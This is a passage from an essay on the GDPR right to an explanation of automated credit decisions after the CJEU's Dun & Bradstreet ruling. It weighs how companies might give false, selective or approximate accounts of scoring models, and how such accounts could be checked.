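"We gave your data equal weighting" is concise and easy to understand, but it appears to have been false of the profile that led to CK being denied a contract. If intelligibility were the only test, it would be a better explanation than the real formula. Under the CJEU's standard it is not, because the explanation has to describe what D&B actually did. CK would still need some way to find out whether it does.

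The Advocate General thought the information should be complete enough for her to check that there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the stated method and the result. The judges did not include this in their answer. They said her right to verify her personal data comes from another part of the GDPR, but they did not say how she could verify an account of the method.

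A few examples might be enough. In the invented case, suppose the rejected woman could see the anonymous record of a man rated 80 for address, 20 for age and 50 for time at address. His ratings are hers with the first two swapped, so equal weighting would give them both 50. He scored 62 and she scored 38, so she could conclude that the bureau had not weighted the items equally, even without learning the true weights. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would allow checks like this, and the Advocate General thought anonymous comparisons could help people understand decisions. If the list could reveal other people's identities, the bureau would have to show it to a court or authority, which would decide how much she could see.

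A company is harder to catch when its explanation is true but leaves out inconvenient facts. The bureau could correctly tell her that she would have passed, with a score of 52, if her ratings for age and time at address had both been 100. But it could leave out that a modest improvement in her address rating would also have been enough. She would conclude that she was too young and had moved too recently, and might never ask why the bureau rated her district so low. The bureau's answer would still fit the judges' suggestion to say how different data would have changed the result.

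Approximations raise a similar difficulty. Páez's earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argued that aiming at understanding lets us relax the requirement that explanations be strictly true. He thought many machine-learning models make that requirement impossible to meet, and he favoured explaining them with simpler models that approximate them. Suppose a bureau replaced its formula with a neural network and gave customers a three-line rule that agreed with the network about 95 per cent of applicants. The rule would give the opposite of the network's decision for 5,000 of every 100,000 people, and it might give the right result for the wrong reason for many of the others. It could be a good way for a manager to understand the network's general behaviour, but it would be a poor answer to an applicant who wanted to know why the network had rejected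 her.

The words "actually applied" seem to exclude such a rule, at least when it gets the person's own case wrong. They cannot exclude all simplification, because the judges also want explanations to be short. The judges do not say how much a company may leave out, and customers will seldom be able to tell how much it has left out. Anyone who receives an unreadable formula can see that it fails the test, but a simple falsehood is caught only if a court, an authority or a determined customer compares it with the real calculation. A company that wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to make its answer simple before making sure that it is true.

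A bureau might also find that no short account of its network is accurate enough. Because complexity is no excuse, it would still owe its customers an explanation it could not give. The judges did not say what should happen then, but the safest course would be to score people with a rule simple enough to explain, even if the network predicted unpaid bills slightly better.
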